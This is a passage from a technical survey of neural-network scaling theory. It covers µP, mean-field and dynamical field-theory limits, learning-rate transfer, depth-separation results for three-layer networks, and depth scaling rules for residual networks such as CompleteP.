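The other answer keeps independent weights but makes the middle ones larger. Yang and Hu (2020) call it the maximal update parametrization, or µP, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. Middle weights start with the usual standard deviation of 1/√N, with no further factor in front of the sum, and only the output weights have size 1/N. A neuron's value is then a sum of N random terms of size 1/√N. By the central limit theorem, it is approximately Gaussian and of order one, and it differs from neuron to neuron.

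Training needs to move each middle weight by only about 1/N to change such a value by order one, because the N changes add up. This table gives typical sizes for a three-layer network with 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer, ignoring constants. Its first column includes the factor 1/N in the weights.

| | Pure 1/N scaling | µP | Lazy regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle weight at the start | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
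| Output weight at the start | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Change in a middle weight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Value in second hidden layer at the start | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in that value | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under µP, a weight in a middle layer changes by only 1% of its starting size, yet the neuron's value changes completely. The distance that individual weights move is therefore a poor guide to feature learning in the middle layers of a deeper network, although it separated the two regimes for two-layer networks.

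With one hidden layer there are no middle weights, and µP coincides with the mean-field limit. "Maximal" in µP means that every layer's weights change as much as they can without the values exploding as N grows. Yang and Hu also prove that, for a broad family of scalings, if training is stable and changes the function, the infinite-width limit either learns features or reduces to a kernel method, but not both. The standard scaling in common software belongs to the kernel group because its learning rate has to shrink like 1/N to keep training stable.

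Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text, illustrates the difference between the lazy limit and feature learning. In the lazy limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that learn features, the two groups separated more clearly as the width grew.

### Following activations instead of weights

Since middle weights have no density, the theory of µP follows the neurons' values. Yang and Hu use a technique called Tensor Programs. They write all of training as a long sequence of two operations, multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a function to each neuron separately. A general theorem gives the distribution of the results after each operation. At any point in training, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. Each draw is a list of one neuron's values on every training example at every step so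 far, instead of a list of weights.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, reach the same limit with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. They describe each layer by correlations. If $h_{\mu}(t)$ is a neuron's value on example μ at time t, the main one is

$$\Phi_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\big\langle\,\sigma(h_\mu(t))\,\sigma(h_\alpha(s))\,\big\rangle$$

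where ⟨·⟩ is the average over the neurons in the layer. A second set of correlations, G, does the same for the gradients that travel backwards. In the next layer up, a neuron's value is

$$h_\mu(t)=u_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\big[\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+A_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\big]\,g_\alpha(s)\,\mathrm{d}s$$

The first term comes from the starting weights and is Gaussian, with the correlations Φ of the layer below. The integral is what training has added. In it, $\Delta_\alpha$ is the error on example α (for the squared loss) and $g_\alpha$ is the neuron's own gradient signal. The term A is a correction, needed because the same weights carry signals forwards and gradients backwards. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0 the integral disappears and the lazy regime remains, and at γ₀ = 1 the equations agree with Yang and Hu's.

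The correlations and the neurons' behavior determine each other, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for them iteratively. They guess the correlations, sample neurons from the equations, recompute the correlations from the sample, and repeat. The amount of computation depends on the data but not on the width. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, Φ is a 10,000 by 10,000 table for each layer. With the 60,000 images of MNIST and the same number of steps, each table would have 36 trillion entries.

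These descriptions also lead to a convergence theorem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that under µP, at any depth, the features of different training examples stay linearly independent throughout training. If training converges, the output weights stop moving, so the features of the last hidden layer, each multiplied by the error on its example, add up to zero. Because the features are linearly independent, every error must then be zero. Pham and Nguyen needed neurons that could represent any function, but linear independence is a weaker property and is enough for a fixed list of examples. The theorem again assumes convergence and smooth activation functions.

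Chen and colleagues compared the scalings on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 8 to 4,096. Under pure 1/N scaling, the features changed but became less diverse as the width grew, while in the lazy regime they stayed diverse but barely changed. Only µP produced features that both changed and stayed diverse. However, the experiments used only ten training images, and with tanh neurons the diversity declined with width under µP too.

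Unlike the results above, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for deep networks of finite width, trained with noise added to the weights. The average training loss falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise and the width. The rate does not get worse as the noise decreases, as it does in the results for noisy two-layer training. For n examples, the width must be at least of order n², ignoring logarithmic factors, and larger still to make the floor small. With 1,000 examples, n² is already a million neurons per layer.

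### Tuning a small network for a large one

µP has a practical consequence that one can test. If hidden values and their changes have the same size at every width, a learning rate that works well in a narrow network should also work in a wide one. Yang and Hu checked part of this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Under the standard scaling, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/N, while under µP it stayed constant.

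The exact rule depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each gradient so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. Middle weights should move by about 1/N, so their learning rate must be proportional to 1/N, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) also states. A learning rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192.

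Yang, Hu and colleagues turned this into a tuning method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The result beat BERT-large's published scores, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also beat the published scores of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using settings from a 40-million-parameter model, with tuning taking 7% of the compute needed for training. These models are small by current standards, but researchers still use and study the method.

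*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for networks of any depth, but only for those without a nonlinearity. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes that the best learning rate may still converge too slowly for transfer to be useful. The question is harder when larger models are also trained for longer.

Transferring a learning rate from one width to another can also fail outright. In a two-layer example in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate approached 0.1 as the width grew, then jumped at width 8,192. This is probably because the two layers have different best learning rates, and the layer that contributes most to learning can change with width. Dividing the second layer's learning rate by 50 made the curves more regular and lowered the loss.

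Results are also mixed in larger applications. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, found that transfer worked but was clearly unstable at large network sizes. According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), transfer helps mainly early in training unless one also adjusts the weight decay. So µP removes the main effect of width on the learning rate, but a rate tuned on a small model still needs checking on a large one.

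### Depth, dimension and data

The convergence theorems give no reason to prefer a deeper network. Nguyen and Pham's theorem gives the same lowest loss at every depth, and Chen and colleagues' theorem gives zero training error at every depth. One would expect this at infinite width, where it no longer matters that deeper networks need fewer neurons to represent functions like the sawtooth. Depth could still affect how quickly a network learns or how many examples it needs, which these theorems do not cover. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations depend on depth, so one can compare depths by solving them for a particular small data set.

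All of these limits hold the depth fixed while the width grows. In very deep networks, the changes from many layers accumulate, and rules such as CompleteP, covered in a later section, adjust for depth as well as width.

Yang and Hu also fix the input dimension d and the number of training steps, and Bordelon and Pehlevan fix the number of examples. With d fixed, the starting weights on the relevant inputs do not shrink, so the limit cannot distinguish a target that needs about d examples from one that needs d², which was the difference between the two staircase targets.

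## Training a three-layer network on the ball function

If no shallow network can approximate a function even roughly, gradient descent may fail to learn it at any depth, so some depth separations may be of no use in training. The ball function g(x) = max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), the cone from the earlier section on depth, is a good test case because two-layer networks of polynomial width cannot approximate it to high accuracy, and the mean-field description can track a three-layer network as it learns.

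### Functions that defeat deep networks too

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, made the objection precise for the Cantor set, a standard fractal. The construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each of n steps, removes the middle third of every remaining piece. Points in the 2^n remaining pieces are labeled +1, and points in the gaps are labeled −1. As with the sawtooth, a deep network can fold the pieces onto one another, so a width of 10 and a depth of 2n + 1 are enough. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons.

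How hard training is depends on where the negative examples lie. If many of them come from the wide gaps of the first few steps, a shallow network can already classify those. If all of them come from the narrow gaps of the last step, a shallow network does hardly better than guessing, and a deep one gets stuck at the start:

1. The pieces left just before the last step have a tiny total length. With high probability, none of the bends in a randomly initialized network falls inside one of them.
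2. The network is therefore linear on each of these pieces.
3. Each piece contains equal shares of positive and negative examples with the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

When n = 50, a network with 101 layers and width 100 is more than large enough to represent the labels. With probability at least 99% over the starting weights, the gradient of the expected loss is exactly zero and the network mislabels half of the inputs. If a share p of the negative examples lies in earlier gaps, no weight's gradient exceeds 2.5p. Gradients estimated from a finite sample are not exactly zero, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that steps based on these noisy estimates are very unlikely to lead to a useful network.

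The outcome depended on the same balance in their experiments, which used a two-dimensional Cantor set with five steps and 50,000 training examples. When the negative examples were spread evenly over all the steps, wide enough networks of depth 5 reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the negative examples moved into the finest gaps. They conjecture more generally that no gradient-based method can learn a function on which shallow networks are exponentially close to guessing.

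Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of this conjecture. They say that a class of networks weakly approximates a target if its best member beats the constant output zero by at least one over a polynomial. If three-layer networks cannot do even that, gradient descent on a deeper network fails too:

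1. At the start, the gradient for any weight is an average over inputs of the target times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.
2. This derivative is a function of the input with bounded slope, so a three-layer network can approximate it.
3. If the average were noticeably different from zero, that three-layer network would weakly approximate the target. Since none does, every entry of the gradient is tiny.
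4. The weights therefore barely move, and the same argument applies again at the next step.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniform on a cube of fixed dimension d, because the three-layer networks in step 2 need a width exponential in d. It also assumes that the activation function is smooth and that training uses the exact gradient of the expected loss, possibly with independent noise added. It does not extend to steps based on single examples, which can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The theorem covers a version of Telgarsky's sawtooth with yes-or-no labels. Rescaling the gradient does not help there, because the gradient is practically zero at finite precision.

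The inner product modulo 2 raises a similar problem. Malach and colleagues consider a family of such functions, each computed over its own unknown subset of positions. Many of these functions separate depth 2 from depth 3, but no efficient method that relies on averages over the data can learn the family, whatever network it uses.

Two-layer networks of polynomial width can approximate the ball function to any fixed accuracy, so Malach and colleagues exclude functions of this type from their result. They leave open whether a network with three or more layers can learn such functions to arbitrary accuracy.

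### A network with one number in the middle

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, proved that a three-layer network can learn the ball function. Their network consists of two blocks:

$$F(x)=\frac1{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\lVert w_i\rVert\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),\qquad f(x)=\frac1{N_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2}\sigma\big(u_jF(x)+b_j\big)$$

where σ is the ReLU. The first block turns the input into a single number F(x), and the second block acts on that number alone. A neuron in the first block is a point in d dimensions and one in the second is a point (u, b) in the plane. Each block therefore has its own distribution over a space of fixed dimension, however wide it is, which avoids the main difficulty with mean-field limits for several layers.

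One can also read this as an ordinary three-layer network in which the middle weight between neurons i and j is u_j‖w_i‖. With block widths of 512 and 128, such a network would normally have 65,536 independent middle weights, but here each weight is the product of one of 512 lengths ‖w_i‖ and one of 128 numbers u_j.

### Three numbers instead of a network

The inputs follow a heavy-tailed radial distribution like the one in the lower bound for two-layer networks. The weight vectors w start with equal length and random directions. At infinite width, the network then simplifies in three steps:

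1. The first block has no preferred direction, so F depends only on ‖x‖. It has no biases, so doubling x doubles F. Therefore F(x) = α‖x‖, where α is about 0.4/√d times the average of ‖w‖² when d is large.
2. As in the two-cloud task, this symmetry lasts throughout training, and only the lengths of the weight vectors change. Here they all change by the same factor.
3. The neurons of the second block start with the same positive bias and with weights u close to zero. Almost every input activates either all of them or none, so they receive nearly the same gradient and stay together. The block behaves like one neuron with weight ū and bias b̄.

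The whole network is now max(0, b̄ + ūα‖x‖), which equals the ball function when b̄ = 1 and ūα = −1. If we ignore clipping, discussed below, the three numbers obey

$$\frac{\mathrm d\bar u}{\mathrm dt}=\alpha G,\qquad \frac{\mathrm d\alpha}{\mathrm dt}=\frac{4C}{\sqrt d}\,\bar u\,\alpha G,\qquad \frac{\mathrm d\bar b}{\mathrm dt}=\mathbb E\left[g(x)-f(x)\right]$$

where C ≈ 0.4, G is the average of (g(x) − f(x))‖x‖, and both averages include only inputs that activate the second block. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that α − 2Cū²/√d stays constant. This constant is close to zero because training starts from small weights. For d = 100, the network should therefore end near ū = −2.3 and α = 0.43.

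These equations also show why training does not stall as it does on the Cantor set. At the start, the output is almost flat and equals b̄ even far outside the ball, where the target is zero. The error there pushes ū below zero. Once ū is negative, the output falls with distance and α starts to grow.

### Keeping the first block round

An infinitely wide two-layer network could also approximate the ball function, so the analysis so far does not separate the two depths. A separation requires the three-layer network to succeed with a polynomial number of neurons.

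With finitely many neurons, F(x) is only approximately α‖x‖. It is slightly too large in some directions and too small in others, so the output errors also depend on direction. Training then updates the neurons unevenly, which could make F vary even more with direction. The usual estimates allow such errors to grow exponentially with training time.

Ren and colleagues divide training into two stages. At the end of the first stage, the network's output drops to zero at a distance of order d^4.5 from the origin, and the second stage has to reduce that distance to 1. During the main part of the first stage, the error in F can grow like e^(t/d^2.5). This part lasts about d^1.5 units of time, so the error grows by a factor of at most about e^(1/d), which is too small to matter.

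The second stage can take time of order d³/ε to reach a loss of ε. Even at the same growth rate, the error could then grow by a factor of e^(√d/ε), which is e^1000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

To rule this out, Ren and colleagues split the loss. Let F̃(x) = α‖x‖ be the ideal output of the first block, and let f̃ be what the network would compute from it. Then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[(g-f)^2\right]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[(g-\tilde f)^2\right]+\frac{\bar u^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\left[(\tilde F-F)^2\right]$$

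Expanding the square on the left also gives a cross term, the average of (g − f̃)(f̃ − f). Where the second block is active, f̃ − f is approximately ū(F̃ − F). The other factor, g − f̃, depends only on ‖x‖. The average of F over inputs of a given length is exactly F̃, so F̃ − F averages to zero over those inputs.

The first part of the loss depends on the first block only through α. Its gradient rescales all the neurons by the same factor, which changes the size of F but not its shape. The second part measures how far F is from a multiple of ‖x‖, so gradient descent on it makes F rounder. Training therefore corrects the finite-width error while it fits the target. The split is only approximate, and the proof must compare the gradients of the loss and of the sum of the two parts, as well as their values. Ren and colleagues show that what the split leaves out can increase the error by at most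 a constant factor over the whole second stage.

### The theorem and what it builds in

The resulting theorem states that, for any ε > 0, the network reaches a loss of at most ε with high probability. The training time and the width N₁ of the first block are polynomial in d and 1/ε, and N₂ is a constant.

These polynomials are large. The lower bound for two-layer networks applies only at errors of order d⁻⁶, where the time bound d³/ε is at least of order d⁹, or 10¹⁸ for d = 100. The theorem does not state an exponent for the width, but its proof requires the relative error of F to be below about ε²/d²³ when the second stage begins. Since sampling errors shrink like 1/√N₁, the proof requires at least on the order of d⁴⁶/ε⁴ neurons. Nevertheless, in a simulation with d = 100, N₁ = 512 and N₂ = 128, the network stayed close to the predicted form throughout training.

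The result also depends on several choices that suit the ball function:

- The middle of the network passes on a single number, which is exactly what a radial target requires.
- The inputs are radial, so the first-layer neurons hardly need to turn.
- Training clips the gradient contribution of each input. The lower bound uses such heavy-tailed inputs that the gradients would otherwise be undefined. After the first stage, clipping no longer has any effect, and Ren and colleagues expect that better-behaved radial inputs would not need it.
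- Training follows gradient flow on the expected loss. An appendix sketches how to replace this with ordinary gradient steps on a polynomial number of fresh examples.

For the ball function, the theorem therefore answers the question that Malach and colleagues left open. The theorem does not answer it for standard networks, which would have to learn during training that one number is enough.

### Learning the ball with fixed neurons

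Itay Safran and Jason Lee proved a related result at about the same time in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*. Their target is the ball indicator, with a radius between 1 and 2, and their network is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\mathrm{erf}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big)$$

where erf is a smooth step function, and clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The hidden neurons keep their random starting weights, and training adjusts only the output weights a_j.

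The hidden layer therefore learns no features. Its neurons' random weight vectors already point in all directions, and some weighted sum of the neurons is at least 1 for most inputs inside the ball and at most 0 for most inputs outside. The clip turns these values into 1 and 0, which matches the indicator on those inputs. Without the clip, the network has two layers and cannot approximate the indicator efficiently. The clip also makes the loss non-convex, so Safran and Lee have to prove that gradient descent converges.

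The training procedure is more realistic than that of Ren and colleagues. It is ordinary gradient descent on a finite list of examples, and it needs no gradient clipping even for heavy-tailed inputs. However, the theorem requires a width of at least 12,000⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁶, in every dimension, and a number of examples of order N³, apart from logarithmic factors. No attempt was made to reduce these constants.

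They adapt the earlier lower bound for heavy-tailed inputs and also prove a new one for two-layer networks. In the new bound, each input is the sum of two random unit vectors, so its length is at most 2. The bound applies only to gradient descent with a standard step size. In this setting, reaching a squared error ε below 1/400 takes time roughly exponential in d or in 1/√ε, whichever is smaller.

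### Networks that find the number themselves

Ren and colleagues asked what happens if the target depends only on the part of x in an unknown subspace. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, solved a similar problem. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, so the length of x carries no information. Let S be an unknown subspace with half the dimensions, and let P_S x be the part of x inside it. Apart from a constant, one of their targets is

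$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{2\lVert P_Sx\rVert^2}{\sqrt d}-\sqrt d\right)$$

which is positive when more than half of the squared length of x lies in S.

The first layer again stays fixed, but the network has ordinary middle weights, which start at zero. Training takes one large gradient step on the middle weights and then fits the output weights. After the first step, each neuron in the second hidden layer receives a multiple of the same function φ(x), plus a random bias. The value φ(x) is an average of the target over all inputs x′, weighted by how similarly the first layer responds to x and x′. Averaging smooths out the kink in the target and leaves approximately a multiple of the quadratic function inside the maximum. The output weights then only have to fit a function of one variable. A single training step thus produces the bottleneck that Ren and colleagues built into their network.

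This takes about d⁴ examples, whereas Safran and Lee's theorem requires d³⁶ or more, according to Nichani and colleagues. However, the error is only guaranteed to fall to order d^(−1/6), which is 0.46 at d = 100 if the constant is 1. A two-layer network needs a width or weights that grow faster than any polynomial in d to match even this error.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train all three layers, one after another. In their main example, the target depends on √d unknown directions in a Gaussian input. It adds up a polynomial of degree 3 along each direction and applies tanh to the scaled total. For d = 100, a rough calculation gives the following numbers of examples:

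| Method | What it can learn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Quadratic part | 10,000 |
| Two-layer network | The 10 directions, and parts up to degree 3 | 1,000 |
| Two-layer network | Parts up to degree 6 | 1,000,000 |
| Three-layer network | The whole function | 1,000 |

The two-layer network reduces the problem from 100 dimensions to 10 but then has to fit a polynomial in 10 variables. The three-layer network also learns the total, a single number, and needs few examples to fit tanh as a function of it.

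Dandi and colleagues prove the three-layer estimate for a restricted class of such targets and a modified training method, which resets the second layer and rescales its gradient. In simulations, they used standard gradient descent without these modifications, still training one layer at a time. The three-layer network had a lower error than their theory allows for any two-layer network trained on the same number of examples. When they trained all layers together, as practitioners do, they saw the same reduction in dimension, but they have no proof for that case.

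| Work | Target | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Ball function | Both blocks together |
| Safran and Lee | Ball indicator | Output weights |
| Nichani and colleagues | Kinked function of a quadratic | Middle weights once, then output weights |
| Dandi and colleagues | Function of a sum of polynomials | All three layers in turn |

None of these theorems covers a standard three-layer network whose layers all train at once. Nichani and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to analyze even two of the three layers training together.

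All four compare two-layer networks with three-layer ones. Results for general depth are scarce, as *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) notes. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the first separation of this kind between constant and logarithmic depth. Its target functions compose quadratic functions over many levels. Constant-depth networks cannot approximate these targets if their activation functions are regular enough and their weight matrices stretch inputs by at most a small power of d. A network with one more layer than the target has levels learns the target efficiently, training one layer at a time and using each example once. The targets belong to a class of hierarchical staircase functions, and the network learns their features level by level.

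## Residual networks with many narrow layers

The mean-field limits described so far let the width grow while the depth stays fixed or increases by only a few layers. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2026, first released in September 2025) lets the depth grow instead. It shows that a very deep residual network trains as if it were infinitely wide, even if each layer has only one neuron.

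A residual network carries a list of D numbers, the hidden state h, from input to output, and each layer adds a correction to it instead of replacing it. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have this structure. Chizat's main example is

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_{j\ell}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_{j\ell}\cdot h^{\ell-1}}{D}\right),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L$$

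Each of the M units in a layer reads the hidden state through D input weights u and writes to it through D output weights v, where D is called the embedding dimension. The network has L residual layers, each containing two layers of weights. It therefore has 2LMD weights, so 100 layers with one unit each have as many weights as one layer with 100 units.

### How layers average out

In a network with L = 100 layers and M = 1 unit per layer, each layer moves the hidden state by one hundredth of its unit's output. Before training, the output weights have random signs, so these steps mostly cancel. Together they move the state by about 1/√100, or 0.1, of a typical unit's output, so the untrained network returns its input almost unchanged.

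Training shifts the weights of all the units in a coordinated way, as in a two-layer network in the mean-field limit. The steps that the layers add to the hidden state then have a nonzero average, so 100 steps of 0.01 add up to a change of order one. Their random parts still add up to only about 0.1.

Ten consecutive layers change the state by only about a tenth, so the ten units in them receive nearly the same input and together act almost like one layer with ten units. The random parts of all LM units average out as they would in a single wide layer, so Chizat calls LM the effective width.

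### An equation in place of layers

As L grows, the layer number becomes a continuous depth s = ℓ/L between 0 and 1, and the hidden state follows an ordinary differential equation:

$$\frac{\partial h(s,x)}{\partial s}=\mathbb{E}\left[v(s)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(s)\cdot h(s,x)}{D}\right)\right]$$

The Neural Mean ODE, as Chizat calls it, has a probability distribution of units (u(s), v(s)) at each depth s. The average over this distribution determines how the state changes. The number of units per layer, M, no longer appears.

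During training, units affect one another only through the hidden state that reaches each unit and the error signal returning from the output. Both depend on averages over many units, so propagation of chaos holds across layers as well as within them. The distribution of units starts out the same at every depth s. Training makes it vary smoothly with s, so neighboring layers still behave like samples from similar distributions.

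The loss is no longer convex in the distributions, as it was in the two-layer theory, because what the units add at one depth passes through the units at later depths. Chizat's theorem therefore shows which path a deep network follows, but not whether that path leads to a low loss.

Earlier work reached similar equations under stronger conditions. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) bounds the error by a constant divided by L but starts every layer from the same weights, whereas in practice each layer's weights are drawn separately at random. Other work let the width M grow with the depth and obtained an error bound of order 1/L + 1/√M, which is uninformative for layers with one unit.

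### The error bound in numbers

Chizat proves that after a fixed number of gradient descent steps, the network differs from its limit, with high probability, by at most a constant times

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}$$

These are the errors of solving the equation numerically. A program would advance through the depth in steps of 1/L, which gives the first term, and estimate the average at each step from M random units. It would use LM samples in total, which gives the second term. The units of a trained network are not independent samples, so the proof pairs each with an ideal twin, as in the two-layer case, and shows that each training step adds only an error of this kind.

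Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, where 1/L corresponds to the learning rate and M to the batch size. For a fixed total LM, a larger M lets more of the computation run in parallel but does not bring the network closer to its limit.

To test the bound, Chizat trained networks with tanh units and D = 10 on ten random pairs of inputs and desired outputs, whose entries had a typical size of 1. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the loss was close to zero. A network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 units stood in for the infinite limit. The distance between its outputs and those of smaller networks, averaged over ten random starts, closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), with both constants adjusted by hand. The formula gives these errors:

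| Layers L | Units per layer M | Depth term | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.0022 | 0.017 |

The networks in the last two rows have the same number of weights, but the one with ten layers is almost five times as far from the limit. Even the network with one unit per layer is within about 2% of the limit, relative to the typical output size. The weights moved by an amount of order one during training, so this was not lazy training.

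The theorem behind this bound treats D as fixed and requires each unit's output to change at a bounded rate when its weights or inputs change. The units in the formula above violate this requirement because they multiply v by a function of u. For them, Chizat proves a separate bound of order 1/L + √(D/(LM)), which holds if M is at least proportional to D and training clips large gradients. In 2,100 further training runs with up to 200 layers, up to 200 units per layer and D up to 100, the errors followed this formula as long as D/(LM) was not large. When D/(LM) is large, errors can compound from layer to layer and grow dramatically.

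### How much each layer should add

The factor 1/(LM) does not fix the size of a layer's contribution, because the output weights v can start at any scale. Let σ_v be their initial standard deviation. A rough calculation gives the largest value at which the units can still learn new features:

1. The error signal b that reaches a unit has D entries of order one. The unit's own gradient signal is q = v·b/D. With random signs in v, its size is about σ_v/√D.
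2. With learning rate η, training changes the unit's activation by about ηq.
3. This change reaches the hidden state through v. Since q itself contains v, the contributions of different units do not cancel, and their average is about (ησ_v²/D)b.
4. To keep the change in the state at order one, η can be at most about D/σ_v². Each activation then changes by ησ_v/√D, or √D/σ_v.

If σ_v is much larger than √D, the activations hardly respond to changes in their own unit's weights, whereas if σ_v = √D, they change by order one. Multiplying √D by 1/(LM) gives the critical residual scale √D/(LM).

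Smaller values of σ_v also allow feature learning, because the output weights soon grow during training. But the network then behaves as if all the output weights had started at zero, so two units in the same layer that start with equal input weights stay equal, which does not happen at the critical scale.

Above the critical scale, each layer becomes linear in its own weights. Chizat calls this the lazy ODE regime. It is less restrictive than the kernel regime: the whole network remains nonlinear in its weights because each layer's contribution passes through the later layers. For fixed D and a residual scale κ times the critical one, the error bound becomes 1/κ + 1/L + κ/√(LM). This limit therefore requires κ to grow, but more slowly than √(LM).

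### CompleteP and language models

When M is proportional to D, as in most transformers, the critical scale is proportional to 1/(L√D). This is equivalent to using µP within each layer and multiplying what the layer adds by a further 1/L. Dey, Zhang and colleagues had already arrived at this factor for transformers in *Don't be lazy* (2025), as part of a set of rules they call CompleteP. Under these rules, the learning rates and weight decay change with width but not with depth, while a small constant in the optimizer, a version of Adam, shrinks with both.

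They compare factors of the form L^(−p), where L is the number of layers and p is between 1/2 and 1. In a simple case, each layer adds L^(−p)·w₂w₁h to the state h, where w₁, w₂ and h are single numbers. For every layer to contribute about 1/L to the change in the state, both weights must change by about L^(p−1). Expanding the product then gives a term linear in the changes, of size 1/L, and a term containing the product of the two changes, of size L^(p−2). The ratio of the second term to the first is L^(p−1), which at 100 layers is a tenth for p = 1/2 and one for p = 1. As L grows, this ratio shrinks to zero unless p = 1, so only p = 1 keeps the layers nonlinear in their weights.

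In their experiments, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers with p = 1, but it shifted with p = 1/2 and with µP alone. They also trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 20 tokens of text per parameter. The losses on new text were:

| Scaling with depth | 32 layers, D = 1,984 | 179 layers, D = 832 |
|---|---|---|
| None (µP alone) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
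| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/L (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Dey and colleagues estimate that CompleteP reaches the same loss as µP alone with 11.8% less computation for the 32-layer model and 34.4% less for the 179-layer model. The average score on a set of language tasks also rose, from 54.3% to 55.2% for the 32-layer model and from 52.0% to 54.3% for the 179-layer model. The estimates of saved computation rely on a scaling curve fitted to only three model sizes. Even with CompleteP, the deeper model did worse than the shallower one, so the rule reduces the disadvantage of great depth but does not make it the best use of parameters.

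Later work supports the 1/L rule but is less consistent on whether 1/√L fails. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) extends the 1/L rule to other optimizers and confirms it for models with 3 to 192 layers. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) builds on the same conditions for another family of optimizers. But *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), whose method builds on CompleteP, did not reproduce the breakdown of transfer that Dey and colleagues report for 1/√L.

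### Larger random steps

The 1/√L rule comes from *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), which recommends it because it maximizes both feature learning and the diversity of features across layers. For a network with 100 layers, the two rules compare as follows, ignoring constants:

| | 1/L | 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's step before training | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All 100 random steps together | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change in one step due to training | 0.01 | 0.01 |
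| All 100 changes together | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear part of a layer's change, relative to the linear part | 1 | 0.1 |

With 1/√L, the random steps no longer average out. The hidden state follows a random walk through the layers, and the limit is a stochastic differential equation. The last row applies only to layers that contain two or more weight matrices. A layer with one matrix W adds Wσ(h), which is linear in W at any scale, so it loses nothing under the 1/√L rule. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives the choice of rule from this difference. In its experiments with GPT-2-style transformers, which have several matrices per layer, the best learning rate was stable with 1/L but shifted with 1/√L.

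Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, describe how networks with one matrix per layer train under the 1/√L rule. Let $H^{(k)}_s$ be one entry of the hidden state at depth s after k training steps, and let $G^{(k)}_s$ be the gradient signal for that entry. In the limit,

$$\mathrm{d}H^{(k)}_s=-\eta\sum_{i<k}\chi_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(H^{(i)}_s)\,\sigma(H^{(k)}_s)\right]G^{(i)}_s\,\mathrm{d}s+\mathrm{d}B^{(k)}_s$$

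where χ_i is the slope of the loss at step i. The sum contains everything that training has added, and B is the random walk due to the starting weights. A similar equation for G runs backwards from the output.

The main difficulty is that signals and gradients pass through the same weights, which requires a correction, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations. Yao and colleagues show that under the 1/√L rule this correction is of order 1/L² per layer, compared with 1/L for the main effect of training. Over L layers it adds up to order 1/L, so it disappears as the depth grows. They checked this by training networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with a separate random copy of the starting weights for the backward pass. In deep enough networks, the loss hardly differed from that of normal training.

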